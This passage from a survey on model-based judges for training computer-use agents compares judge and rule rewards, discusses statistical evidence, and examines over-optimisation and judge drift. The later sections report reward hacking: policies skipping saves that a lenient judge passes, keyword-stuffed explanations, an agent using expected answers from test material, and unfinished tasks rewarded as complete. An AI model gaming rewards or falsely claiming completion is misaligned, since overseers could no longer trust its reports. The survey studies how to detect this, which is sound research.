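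These results weaken the case for distilling step labels to improve accuracy. The case for distilling to save compute is stronger, because a 9B student needs much less per token than a 27B model. A developer could also train a small model on labels from the adaptive groups, but the student would then learn that method's many false alarms too.

### What a student inherits

A student model also learns its teachers' mistakes. Using several strong judges only partly reduces this problem, because they tend to fail on the same runs. If every judge accepts a run in which the agent didn't save the document, the run passes OS-Shepherd's agreement filter with the label "success", and the student learns to accept such runs too. In the tests by Lin and colleagues described earlier, about 10% of the pass verdicts were wrong even when three judgments agreed, although those judges were weaker.

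The filter also removes runs on which the judges disagree, which are probably among the hardest. This may be one reason why OS-Shepherd-9B trails Claude Opus 4.8 by 7.8 points of balanced accuracy on the hard subset but only 3.7 points on the full set. The GRPO stage gives the student extra training on false successes, but only on those correctly labeled as failures.

Sun and colleagues found that both OS-Shepherd models, like other judges, have difficulty rating how closely a successful run kept to the user's intent.

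SEAgent's filter checks GPT-4o's judgments independently, because OSWorld's rules don't share GPT-4o's biases. It can remove a false accept even if every model would make the same mistake. But it works only for tasks that have a rule, and it passes on any errors in the rules.

SeekJudge's controls mainly address a different risk, that of test answers leaking into training. Wan and colleagues made sure that no training goal appeared in the benchmarks or in the reinforcement-learning tasks, and neither prompt search used benchmark labels. The environments still overlap somewhat, since some of the web runs come from WebArena and WorkArena, which also supplied runs for AgentRewardBench.

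These controls don't remove the teachers' mistakes, and CUAStepBench is poorly suited to revealing them. The researchers kept only runs that left the teachers unsure, which excluded runs the teachers had judged confidently but wrongly. A student that had learned those mistakes would lose no points for them. AgentRewardBench is a better test because other researchers chose its runs. SeekJudge-9B's F1 there is 14.0 points above CUAJudge's, so any errors it inherited didn't cancel its advantage on web tasks.

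Some of the errors a student could inherit come from the teacher's missing knowledge of the software. Shang and colleagues examined 63 mistakes by their own judge and attributed 26 to this cause, 14 to misreading the screen or an interaction, 12 to overlooking part of the instruction, and 11 to overrating a group's contribution. In one case of missing knowledge, the judge treated the password manager as the right place to change cookie settings. A student trained on such labels would learn to treat the wrong menu as correct, and more labels from the same teacher wouldn't fix it.

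### Judging while the agent is still running

Even a judge that needs little compute slows training if the agent has to wait for it. SeekJudge reduces the wait by writing its timeline of the run while the agent is still working. It uses the gaps after each action, when the agent's GPUs sit idle while the application responds.

The training program sends each screenshot and action to a separate server as soon as it is available. The server puts them in order and schedules the work, so a trainer can add the judge without rewriting the training code. Wan and colleagues found that this setup cut the average time per round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. The saving was largest in Chrome, at 14.4 seconds.

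Shang and colleagues score each run in the background after it finishes, while the agent starts the next one. Without step scoring, their system collected 92.3 runs an hour. This fell to 60.3 when the agent had to wait for its scores, but only to 87.9 with background scoring.

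## Training with a judge against training with a rule

Human labels show how often a judge is right, but not which reward produces the better agent. The most direct test is to train two copies of one policy, one with rewards from a judge and the other with rewards from a rule, and compare them on new tasks. Few researchers have done this. For example, the training experiments with VAGEN and VeriCUA compared judges only with other judges.

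### What a fair comparison needs

Both copies of the agent should train on the same tasks with the same algorithm and settings, so that only the reward differs. The rule should check the final state, because reference matching penalises valid alternatives and is an easier baseline for the judge to beat. If the judge gives a graded score and the rule gives only a pass or fail, that difference could explain the result. Reinforcement learning results vary between runs, so each reward needs several.

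For the same number of training steps, a judge uses more compute than a rule. A rule needs almost none, while a judge needs GPUs and can delay training. Even with SeekJudge's faster scheduling, about a sixth of the time in each round of interaction was overhead, mostly waiting for the judge. Training with a rule could use most of that time for more interaction.

The test should also measure success independently of both rewards. The copy trained on rules may benefit if rules score the test, because it may have learned what rules accept, and the copy trained on a judge may likewise have learned what models accept, which would help it if a model scores the test. Human labels would avoid both problems, but labelling all of the about 7,000 test attempts in the SeekJudge experiment described next would take more than 5,000 hours at OSReward's rate of 47 minutes per run. People could label a sample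 instead.

### SeekJudge's experiment

Wan and colleagues came closest to meeting these requirements. They trained two policies, the open GUI agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B and the general vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. The tasks came from three OSWorld domains: Chrome (23 for training and 23 for testing), LibreOffice's presentation program Impress (24 and 23), and OS, which covers the operating system itself (12 and 12).

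A separate copy of the model was trained for each combination of policy, domain and reward. Training lasted 75 steps, with eight tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. Because there were so few tasks, each came up about 25 times in Chrome and Impress and 50 times in OS.

OSWorld's rules measured success in both training and testing. The researchers tested the policy every 15 training steps, running it three times on each test task. The test scores below are averages over all five checkpoints. CUAJudge, OS-Themis and the rules gave pass-or-fail rewards, while SeekJudge combined its score for the whole trajectory with the average of its scores for individual steps.

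| Policy | Reward | Chrome, test (%) | Impress, test (%) | OS, test (%) | Average, test (%) | Average, training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Rules | 12.75 | 30.43 | 25.56 | 22.91 | 46.55 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | CUAJudge | 13.91 | 33.48 | 26.11 | 24.50 | 37.72 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OS-Themis | 10.14 | 32.46 | 25.00 | 22.53 | 17.56 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | SeekJudge | 16.23 | 38.84 | 28.89 | 27.99 | 38.86 |
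| Qwen3-VL-8B | Rules | 14.49 | 49.28 | 26.67 | 30.15 | 56.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | CUAJudge | 14.20 | 40.58 | 20.56 | 25.11 | 45.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OS-Themis | 11.01 | 40.87 | 25.00 | 25.63 | 42.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SeekJudge | 20.58 | 50.14 | 24.17 | 31.63 | 48.91 |

SeekJudge beat the rules in five of the six combinations of policy and domain, and trailed them by 2.5 points with Qwen3-VL-8B on OS tasks. Its average test success was 29.8%, compared with 26.5% for the rules, 24.8% for CUAJudge and 24.1% for OS-Themis. The other two judges were close to the rules with UI-TARS but about 5 points behind with Qwen, so replacing a rule with a judge can make the agent worse.

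Both policies reached their highest training success when trained with the rules, which is unsurprising because the same programs supplied the reward and measured success.

Wan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, SeekJudge is the first model-based reward to match or surpass a benchmark's own rules in online reinforcement learning. SeekJudge's lead is more impressive because the test was scored with rules, which should, if anything, have favoured the policies trained on rules.

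### How strong the evidence is

Wan and colleagues repeated three training runs to estimate how much of the 3.3-point lead could be chance. The pairs of results implied that test scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 2.0 × √2 = 2.8 points. Averaging over six comparisons divides this by √6, giving a standard error of 1.15 points, so the lead is 2.9 times its standard error.

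That would normally be strong evidence, but three pairs of runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. In a t-test that allows for this, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance, in either direction, is about 6%. The lead also varied widely, from −2.5 to +8.4 points. Treating the six combinations as a sample of the policies and domains a trainer might use raises the standard error to about 1.6 points.

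Most of SeekJudge's lead comes from UI-TARS, where it was 5.1 points ahead. With Qwen it was 1.5 points ahead, less than one standard error for three comparisons (1.6 points). Its loss on the OS tasks is also small enough to be due to chance.

The standard error leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test tasks. Each OS score comes from 15 attempts at each of the same 12 tasks, so each task is worth 8.3 points. Repeated attempts make the scores on these tasks more precise but don't show whether the lead would hold on others.

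Averaging over checkpoints smooths out fluctuations, but it has a similar limitation because it favours a reward that helps early in training. SeekJudge was ahead at all five checkpoints, but test success with the rules was still rising steadily and might have caught up with longer training. CUAJudge and OS-Themis both finished below their scores at step 15.

The comparison also lacks scores for the untrained policies, so it doesn't show how much any reward improved test performance. This omission matters most for UI-TARS, which reached 46.55% training success with the rules and only 17.56% with OS-Themis. But its two test averages were within half a point of each other, so much of what it learned from the rules seems not to have carried over to new tasks.

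### The regressor fitted to rules

SeekJudge's reward in this experiment depended partly on rules. Before training, Wan and colleagues collected about 1,000 attempts by the base policy at tasks from the three domains and used OSWorld's rules to label each one a success or a failure. They then used these labels to fit the regressor that turns SeekJudge's scores for a run into a single trajectory score. They did not adjust CUAJudge or OS-Themis in this way.

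This could have helped SeekJudge, because the regressor was fitted on attempts from the same domains and learned which scores best predict a pass under the same rules that would measure the final result. But the regressor has only five inputs and no information about which task it is scoring, so it could memorise little about individual tasks. GRPO also compares attempts at the same task, so raising all their scores equally would have no effect.

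To check how much the special fit contributed to SeekJudge's lead on Impress, the researchers also trained UI-TARS there with the regressor they used for offline benchmarks. UI-TARS then reached 36.52% on the test tasks, compared with 30.43% when trained with the rules and 38.84% with the specially fitted regressor, so the special fit doesn't explain most of the lead. The 36.52% result is also more relevant to anyone training an agent on software that has no rules, since the special fit would be impossible there.

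However, SeekJudge already had its largest lead with UI-TARS on Impress. The same check with Qwen, or on OS tasks, would have been a harder test. The offline regressor also depends partly on rules. A third of the weight in its fit went to OmniGUIRewardBench, which takes its labels from rules and includes runs by UI-TARS-1.5-7B. A regressor fitted only to the human labels of AgentRewardBench judged runs almost as accurately, so a version without rules would probably work, but the researchers didn't train a policy with one.

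### Why a judge might train a better policy

One possible advantage of a judge is its graded reward, which can distinguish between attempts that a rule would score equally. Wan and colleagues tested this with three versions of SeekJudge's reward, again using UI-TARS on Impress.

| Reward | Training success (%) | Test success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, pass or fail | 43.00 | 30.43 |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 21.08 | 35.94 |
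| SeekJudge, graded trajectory score | 24.25 | 33.62 |
| SeekJudge, graded trajectory score plus average step score | 30.06 | 38.84 |

The pass-or-fail version was 5.5 points ahead of the rules, so grading can't be the main reason for SeekJudge's lead here. Replacing the pass-or-fail verdict with a graded score lowered test success by 2.3 points, and adding the step scores then raised it by 5.2. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so these results don't reliably rank the three versions.

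CUAJudge and OS-Themis also outperformed the rules in this setting, with 33.48% and 32.46%. The rules may therefore have performed unusually badly here, because of an unlucky run or faulty checks for some training tasks. Faulty checks are plausible because Cui and colleagues found that even the repaired OSWorld-Verified checks produced wrong rejections. However, the test used the same kind of rules.

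The policies may also have overfitted to the small training sets. With hundreds of attempts at each task, a policy can learn an exact sequence of clicks that satisfies one check. An imperfect judge might make this harder by rewarding a wider range of attempts. The figures partly fit this explanation, because the policy trained on SeekJudge's pass-or-fail verdicts had half the training success of the one trained on rules but did better on the test. But overfitting normally makes test success level off or fall, and average test success kept rising with rule-based training. If small training sets explain the result, the judge's advantage should shrink as the number of tasks grows. CUA-Gym's agents trained with rules on hundreds of times as many tasks as any of these domains had.

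Graded rewards can still help in other settings. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) tested an agent with and without partial credit for completing items on a checklist. Without partial credit, the average score over eight benchmarks fell from 53.4% to 51.2%, although three scores rose. Rules can also give partial credit, as CUA-Gym's do, so a stricter test of SeekJudge would compare its graded reward with one from a rule that gives partial credit.

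Wan and colleagues also tested the variant that gives each action its own advantage. An action's reward was the run's reward plus twice the action's step score, and GRPO compared it with the rewards of all the actions in the eight attempts.

| Policy | Change on Chrome (points) | Change on Impress (points) | Change on OS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | −1.7 | +1.5 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.9 | −4.6 | +10.3 |

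The variant lowered the average by 3.4 points with UI-TARS and barely changed it with Qwen, as one might expect from step labels that are often wrong. The score on the 12 OS tasks rose by 10 points in one case and fell by 10 in the other, which would be surprising if identical runs differed by only about 2 points. Results on these tasks, including those in the main experiment, may therefore vary more than the standard error implies.

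### PRO-CUA and reference matching

PRO-CUA, the step-level method by He and colleagues, also beat a baseline they call rule-based. But the baseline's rule compared each action with one from a successful run, so the experiment doesn't compare a judge with a check of the final state. GPT-5 scored the final tests, so the result also relies on a model's judgment.

In a test that helps explain where a step-level judge gets its advantage, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with different rewards on the same set of screens, all from successful runs. On the web benchmark WebVoyager, the untrained model succeeded on 27.5% of tasks. Reference matching raised this to 34.7%, a Qwen3-VL-4B judge to 36.6% and a GPT-5-mini judge to 36.8%. The judges' labels therefore raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points more than reference matching did.

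The full PRO-CUA method reached 42.4%, because the judge could also score actions from failed runs, where no reference exists. About three quarters of its lead over reference matching seems to come from this extra data. With an 8B policy, PRO-CUA also led, by 9.4 points. The results were much closer on Online-Mind2Web, a harder web benchmark, where PRO-CUA was 1.1 points behind reference matching with the 4B policy and 2.0 points ahead with the 8B one.

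The two judges produced nearly equal policies, although GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions and Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%. He et al. suggest that this difference had little effect because GRPO compares actions within a group.

### Judges compared with other judges

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL policies on 96 phone tasks that a larger model had generated, with four attempts at each task per pass. They then tested the policies on AndroidWorld.

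| Reward | AndroidWorld, 4B policy (%) | AndroidWorld, 8B policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| SEAgent's judge | 47.8 | 50.0 |
| ZeroGUI's method, 235B model | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| OS-Themis, 8B model | 50.9 | 53.4 |
| OS-Themis, 235B model | 51.3 | 54.7 |

OS-Themis gave the best results with both policies, and its smaller version did almost as well as the larger one. In a bigger run with 1,024 generated tasks, the 4B policy reached 55.6%. These gains show that a judge's verdicts can improve an agent on a test scored by rules. However, no policy in this experiment was trained with rule-based rewards. Li and colleagues relied mainly on rules to measure success on their 64 validation tasks, so they may have been able to compare the two kinds of reward.

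OS-Themis did much worse in Wan and colleagues' OSWorld experiment, where its average was below the rules' average. That experiment used different tasks, policies and training settings, and OS-Themis passed fewer runs than the rules did throughout Qwen's training. A judge that works well on one platform may therefore need retesting before a trainer uses it on another.

On live websites, there is often no rule to compare the judge with. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B agent on about 2,200 web tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. (This is a different Yang from the author of ZeroGUI.) Learning to imitate 412 successful runs first raised the agent's average on three web benchmarks from 39.3% to 52.0%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 68.4%.

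The researchers also trained an 8B judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts for 12,500 attempts. An agent trained with this judge averaged 68.3%, scoring 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager but 4.7 points higher on DeepShop, a set of shopping tasks. Using the 8B judge also saved about $545 in GPT-4.1 fees per training run. An untrained Qwen3-VL-8B judge did much worse. It gave the agent higher rewards during training, but the agent's success on the test tasks fell well behind.

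OpenWebRL is good evidence that a distilled judge can replace its teacher, and that judges can be used to train strong agents where rules are unavailable. It provides no evidence about whether a judge or a rule is the better reward where both are available.

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tested a very simple judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, which received only the instruction and the final screenshot. They trained UI-TARS with proximal policy optimisation on either the judge's raw verdicts or verdicts corrected for its error rates, which they estimated on separate tasks with human labels. They used the same correction formula as Cai and colleagues.

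| Reward | macOSWorld (%) | Windows Agent Arena (%) | OSWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| Raw verdicts, one policy for all systems | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| Corrected verdicts, one policy for all systems | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Raw verdicts, separate policies | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
| Corrected verdicts, separate policies | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

Even training on the judge's raw verdicts improved the agent on every benchmark, which is encouraging because a judge that reads only the last screen misses many mistakes. But without a policy trained on rule-based rewards for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the possible improvement training with the judge achieved.

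The benefit of the correction is harder to interpret. With a separate policy for each operating system, the correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides the result by a constant. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that, in theory, this doesn't change what the policy learns on average. Yet the correction helped most here, by 5.1 points on average. It helped by only 1.6 points with a single policy for all systems, where different error rates could make it useful. Larger updates or chance may explain part of the gain.

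### Evidence since July 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated SeekJudge's experiment as of early October 2026. Shang and colleagues came close when they trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, Impress and LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, Calc, and included SeekJudge as an alternative source of step rewards. But their own method supplements a rule-based outcome reward, so it doesn't test whether a judge can replace one.

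*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a judge that combines general criteria for a category of tasks with specific criteria for the current instruction. Training with this judge raised an agent's success rate by 4.23 points, more than the other judges in the comparison did. *GSAR* (2026) bases the reward for phone agents on the interface elements that matter in a successful end state, and reports that reward design strongly affects the trained agent's performance.

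Rules are still used in much larger training runs. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 397-billion-parameter model, with rewards from programs that check the final state and give partial credit where appropriate. The agent's score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770 after 800 updates, then fell to 0.762 by the end of the run at 1,000. No comparable model was trained on a judge's verdicts, and SeekJudge's comparison used policies about a fiftieth of the size.

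## Over-optimisation and judge drift

A judge's error rates apply to the kind of runs they were measured on. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy towards runs that the judge passes, whether or not they succeeded. A judge that tested well before training can therefore become much less accurate later in training, even if the judge is unchanged.

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the judge's score but true success no longer rises at the same rate. This can happen if an agent trains on tasks that require editing and saving a document, and the judge passes every run in which the edit is correct but unsaved.

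1. The policy samples its actions, so its attempts at a task vary. In about 1% of them, it makes the right edit and stops without saving.
2. The judge wrongly passes these runs. At that frequency, at least one turns up in about 8% of groups of eight attempts.
3. Unless the whole group passes, the unsaved run gets a positive advantage, so the updated policy skips the save a little more often. The next batch then contains more unsaved runs for the judge to pass.
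4. Unsaved edits become common, and the false-accept rate from the earlier test no longer holds.

The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Kind of run | Chance that the judge passes it (%) | Share of runs before training (%) | Share of runs after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited and saved | 90 | 20 | 30 |
| Edited but not saved | 100 | 1 | 40 |
| Any other failure | 10 | 79 | 30 |

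Before training, the judge passes 27% of all runs and has a false-accept rate of 11%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8's in OSReward. After training, it passes 70% of runs, although true success has risen only from 20% to 30%. Its pass rate for each kind of run is unchanged, but its overall false-accept rate has risen to 61%, and its recall minus its false-accept rate has fallen from 0.79 to 0.29.

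A test before training could easily miss the problem. A sample of 100 failed runs would contain about one unsaved edit on average, and 28% of such samples would contain none. Unsaved edits also earn slightly more reward on average than properly saved ones, because the judge rejects a tenth of the saved documents, so the policy that scores best under this judge never saves. Training can produce this policy without any planned deception if it rewards accidental unsaved edits often enough.

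### The scaling study of 2022

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models that answer written prompts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a true score for every answer, which would have cost too much to collect from people. Instead, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth, or "gold". They used this model to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

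Next, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. Some experiments used proximal policy optimisation, and others used best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy.

They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original. This is zero when both give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed

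R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each experiment. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Setting the derivative of R to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). According to the formula, the whole gain has disappeared by the time d is e times as large, or about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

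Gao and colleagues give two main explanations for the difference between the proxy and gold scores. First, choosing answers for a high proxy score partly selects for answers that the proxy overrates by chance. In their simplest model, this slows the rise in the gold score but can't make it fall. Second, the policy produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and they attribute the fall mainly to this. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the proxy's training data, but the policy eventually writes answers so long that extra length no longer helps. A GUI equivalent would be a confident closing summary, which might usually accompany success until training makes the policy write one every time.

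The study's gold score came from a model, so it leaves out the mistakes people make when they label answers. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curve might not hold for stronger policies.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality, and the 2022 formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature involved.

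Gao and colleagues didn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Beyond a K of about log M, moving the policy further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million, which doubles log M, raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

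These formulas describe graded scores for written answers, and nobody appears to have fitted such a curve to GUI agents. A GUI judge often gives only a pass or a fail, and a policy's early actions change what it encounters later. The studies are a good reason to expect a peak in GUI training, but a trainer can't use them to predict when it will come.

### Judged and rule-checked success in SeekJudge's experiment

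Wan and colleagues measured over-optimisation most directly for GUI agents. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B with each reward and scored every training run with OSWorld's rules. When a judge supplied the reward, the rules' scores didn't affect training, so they served as an independent check. The table shows how the judge's and the rules' pass rates changed over 75 steps, averaged over Chrome, Impress and OS tasks. The gap is the judge's pass rate minus the rules'.

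| Reward | Rise in judged success (points) | Rise in rule-checked success (points) | Rise the rules didn't confirm (points) | Gap at start (points) | Gap at end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

Under CUAJudge, the rules confirmed only about a sixth of the apparent improvement, compared with roughly two thirds under SeekJudge and OS-Themis. CUAJudge passed fewer runs than the rules at the start of training but many more by the end. A trainer who tested it only at the start would have worried about missed successes and had no warning that it would later become too lenient.

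A large gap can open quickly, since training lasted only 4,800 attempts per domain, or about a day. The pass rates are moving averages that give a weight of 0.95 to earlier values, which blurs the start and end of a run this short. The difference between SeekJudge's 4.2 points and OS-Themis's 2.9 is too small to mean much, because training success varied by about 2 points between repeated runs. CUAJudge's 25.0 points are far outside that range.

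### Why the gap is an imperfect measure

The gap combines two kinds of disagreement:

gap = share of runs that only the judge passes − share of runs that only the rule passes

A gap of −7.4 points could mean that no runs passed only the judge and 7.4% passed only the rule, or that 10% passed only the judge and 17.4% passed only the rule. OS-Themis's negative gap therefore doesn't show that it made few false accepts. CUAJudge's final gap, however, does show that by the end at least 17.7% of the training runs passed the judge and failed the rule.

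Some of those runs may have been real successes. Suppose a user asks for a copy of a report without specifying a file name, but the rule accepts only "report_copy.docx". If the policy learns to make the copy under another name, true success and judged success both rise while rule-checked success stays level. The gap then looks like exploitation of the judge when the fault is in the rule. The gap also misses bad runs that pass both the judge and the rule, however common they become.

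With so few tasks, a single faulty rule can have a large effect. One bad check among the 12 OS training tasks could account for up to 8.3 points in that domain and 2.8 points in the three-domain average, so rule errors could plausibly explain SeekJudge's unconfirmed 4.2 points. They could explain all of CUAJudge's 25.0 points only if about 15 of the 59 tasks had checks that reject valid work and the policy went from never passing the judge on those tasks to always passing it. Cui and colleagues found wrong rejections in only about 9% of Claude's runs on OSWorld-Verified, so most of CUAJudge's gap probably came from false accepts.

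Human labels for the disputed runs from several stages of training would settle the question. Wan and colleagues' blind re-check of 71 disagreements can't settle it, because the runs came from an existing benchmark, not from policies trained against a judge.

The gap also poorly predicts which policy will do best on new tasks. The Qwen policies trained with CUAJudge and OS-Themis were about equally weak on the test tasks, although their unconfirmed gains differed by 22 points. One judge apparently rewarded too many failures, while the other withheld reward from many runs that the rules passed.

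### Documented cases in agent training

The clearest case from web agents is in OpenWebRL, where Yang and colleagues used an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. The policy earned higher training rewards than with the other judges but had much lower test success, which shows that the extra reward did not come from better performance. The higher reward alone would prove little, because a lenient judge gives more reward even to an unchanged policy.

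Yang and colleagues call this reward hacking but don't describe what the policy learned to do. It could have found a kind of run that the judge always passed, or it could have learned slowly from a judge with a small margin. Human labels from early and late in training would help separate these explanations. Yang and colleagues also report only a single comparison, which isn't enough to estimate how often an untrained judge would lead to the same outcome.

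False completion claims are an obvious candidate for such an exploit. ZeroGUI and SeekJudge both guard against them, but neither measured whether they became more common during training. The evidence for this exploit in GUI training is therefore indirect.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a more detailed case involving another kind of agent, in which an automatic loop rewrote the agent's prompt to raise a model judge's score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords in the agent's explanations, and the loop produced a prompt that made the agent begin every explanation with a standard introduction full of them. The score rose, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The loop changed only the prompt, not the model's parameters, so over-optimisation can occur without reinforcement learning.

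*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a more extreme failure. A vision-language model judged an agent on an object-assembly task and often signalled success before the assembly was complete. The agent learned to get a high reward from the judge without ever completing the task. A GUI judge that checks every screen for success could be vulnerable to the same mistake, since one premature pass is enough to reward an unfinished task.

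### Two kinds of judge drift

Judge drift is a change in the accuracy of a judge's verdicts during training. It can happen because the policy starts to produce runs unlike those used to test the judge. The judge's error rates then change, even though its model and prompt stay the same. Over-optimisation usually involves judge drift, but drift can also be harmless or even helpful. For example, if the policy learns to open the saved file before finishing, its successes become easier to recognise.

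Drift can also start with the judge. A trainer may retrain it or edit its prompt, or the company that provides the model may update it. The same recorded run can then get a different verdict. Recall figures from Sun and colleagues imply that, with the same prompt, GPT-5.2 passed about 36% of OSReward's 1,019 runs and GPT-5.5 about 47%. Switching from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 during training could therefore raise judged success by about 11 points without any change in the agent.

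Neither kind of drift is the same as random variation between repeated samples, which averages out over many runs while drift remains.

A trainer can tell over-optimisation from judge drift by keeping the original judge and a set of labelled runs from before training, then labelling some of the current policy's runs. The next table illustrates this test with invented false-accept rates.

| Judge | Runs from before training (%) | Runs from the current policy (%) |
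|---|---|---|
| Original version | 11 | 30 |
| Updated version | 18 | 38 |

The change in the policy's behaviour added 19 points (across the first row), and the update to the judge added 7 (down the first column). Repeating the test with the same judge on the same runs would show how much the figures vary by chance.

None of the GUI studies described so far ran this full test. Wan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a controlled measurement of drift caused by the policy, because it compares several judges with rules throughout training, but it reports pass rates rather than each judge's false accepts and false rejects. In OpenWebRL, Yang and colleagues tested judges on 500 runs from different stages of training, and their distilled judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of them. This single figure covers all stages, so it doesn't show a trend, and it counts mistakes shared by both judges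 as agreement.

These studies include no controlled measurement of drift caused by changing the judge. None of them switched judges partway through training and compared the resulting policy with one trained on a fixed judge, so how much damage an unnoticed judge update would do is unknown.

### Checking the judge during training

According to Hu and colleagues, keeping a judge reliable under sustained optimisation is an open problem. The best-supported remedies begin by measuring the judge's reliability more than once. *Weblica* (2026), which trains web agents with GPT-4o as the judge, reports 88% agreement with human evaluations. This is useful evidence that a judge is good enough to start with, but a single overall figure can't show whether it got worse as the policy changed.

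Repeated human checks are slow. At OSReward's rate of 47 minutes per run, labelling 100 runs that the judge passed would take about 78 hours. If 80 of them were real successes, the estimated precision would be 80%, plus or minus about 8 points. Five such checks would take nearly 400 hours. A stronger model could review the same 100 runs for about $10 at Claude Opus 4.8's prices, but it would miss any mistakes it shared with the judge.

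Checking a judge against rules takes much less work. A trainer could add some tasks with rule-based verifiers to a training set that is otherwise scored by a judge, then compare the rules' verdicts with the judge's on those tasks at every step. This would have shown that CUAJudge's gap was growing. Most of the work is in writing and maintaining the rules, and the comparison can't detect an exploit that works only on open-ended tasks.

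*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* suggests another check. In one of its self-improvement loops, an agent used the expected answer given in the test material. The researchers discovered this because the test set happened to include a case that no honest agent could pass, and the agent passed it. A GUI trainer could deliberately add a few such tasks, for instance by asking for a total from a file that doesn't exist. If the agent reports a total and the judge passes the run, that is a false accept. The check takes few attempts, but it finds only exploits that also work on impossible tasks.

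### Freezing or retraining the judge

Keeping one version of the judge, with its prompt and threshold fixed, prevents drift caused by changes to the judge. Wan and colleagues froze the regressor that produces SeekJudge's trajectory score before training began. Freezing an open model that the trainer runs costs little apart from the GPUs. With a commercial model, the trainer depends on the provider to keep the old version available. A fixed judge also keeps its weaknesses, so the policy can learn to exploit them throughout training. SeekJudge's gap still grew by 4.2 points with the regressor frozen.

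Retraining the judge on the policy's own runs addresses those weaknesses. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a trainer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the gold score rises by

βd log k

This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Under those assumptions, k rounds also multiply the peak's height and the distance to it by k. Gao and colleagues say the result must break down when k gets large. They didn't test it by training in rounds.

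According to Hu and colleagues, WebRL applies the idea to web agents by training its reward model on runs from the current policy. OpenWebRL offers better evidence that suitable training data helps, since the policy improved steadily with the distilled judge but not with the untrained judge of the same size. But the distilled judge learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts on all kinds of runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding fresh false accepts or of updating the judge repeatedly.

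The 12,500 GPT-4.1 verdicts used to train that judge would cost about $158 at OpenWebRL's prices, while human labelling at OSReward's rate would take about 9,800 hours. However, model labels pass on the labelling model's mistakes.

Every update to the judge also changes the reward during training. A judge corrected on a handful of false accepts may become too strict elsewhere, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* found that a judge tuned on a small set of cases agreed much less with the reference in general. A trainer should therefore test each new version on separate labelled runs, including clear successes, and switch versions only between batches, because attempts in one GRPO group are comparable only if the same version scored them all.

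### Limiting the policy, raising the threshold and stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At a given KL distance from the original model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy overstated it by more when the penalty was used. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The penalty also requires extra computation to compare the policy with the original model, and it can limit real improvement as well as exploitation of the reward.

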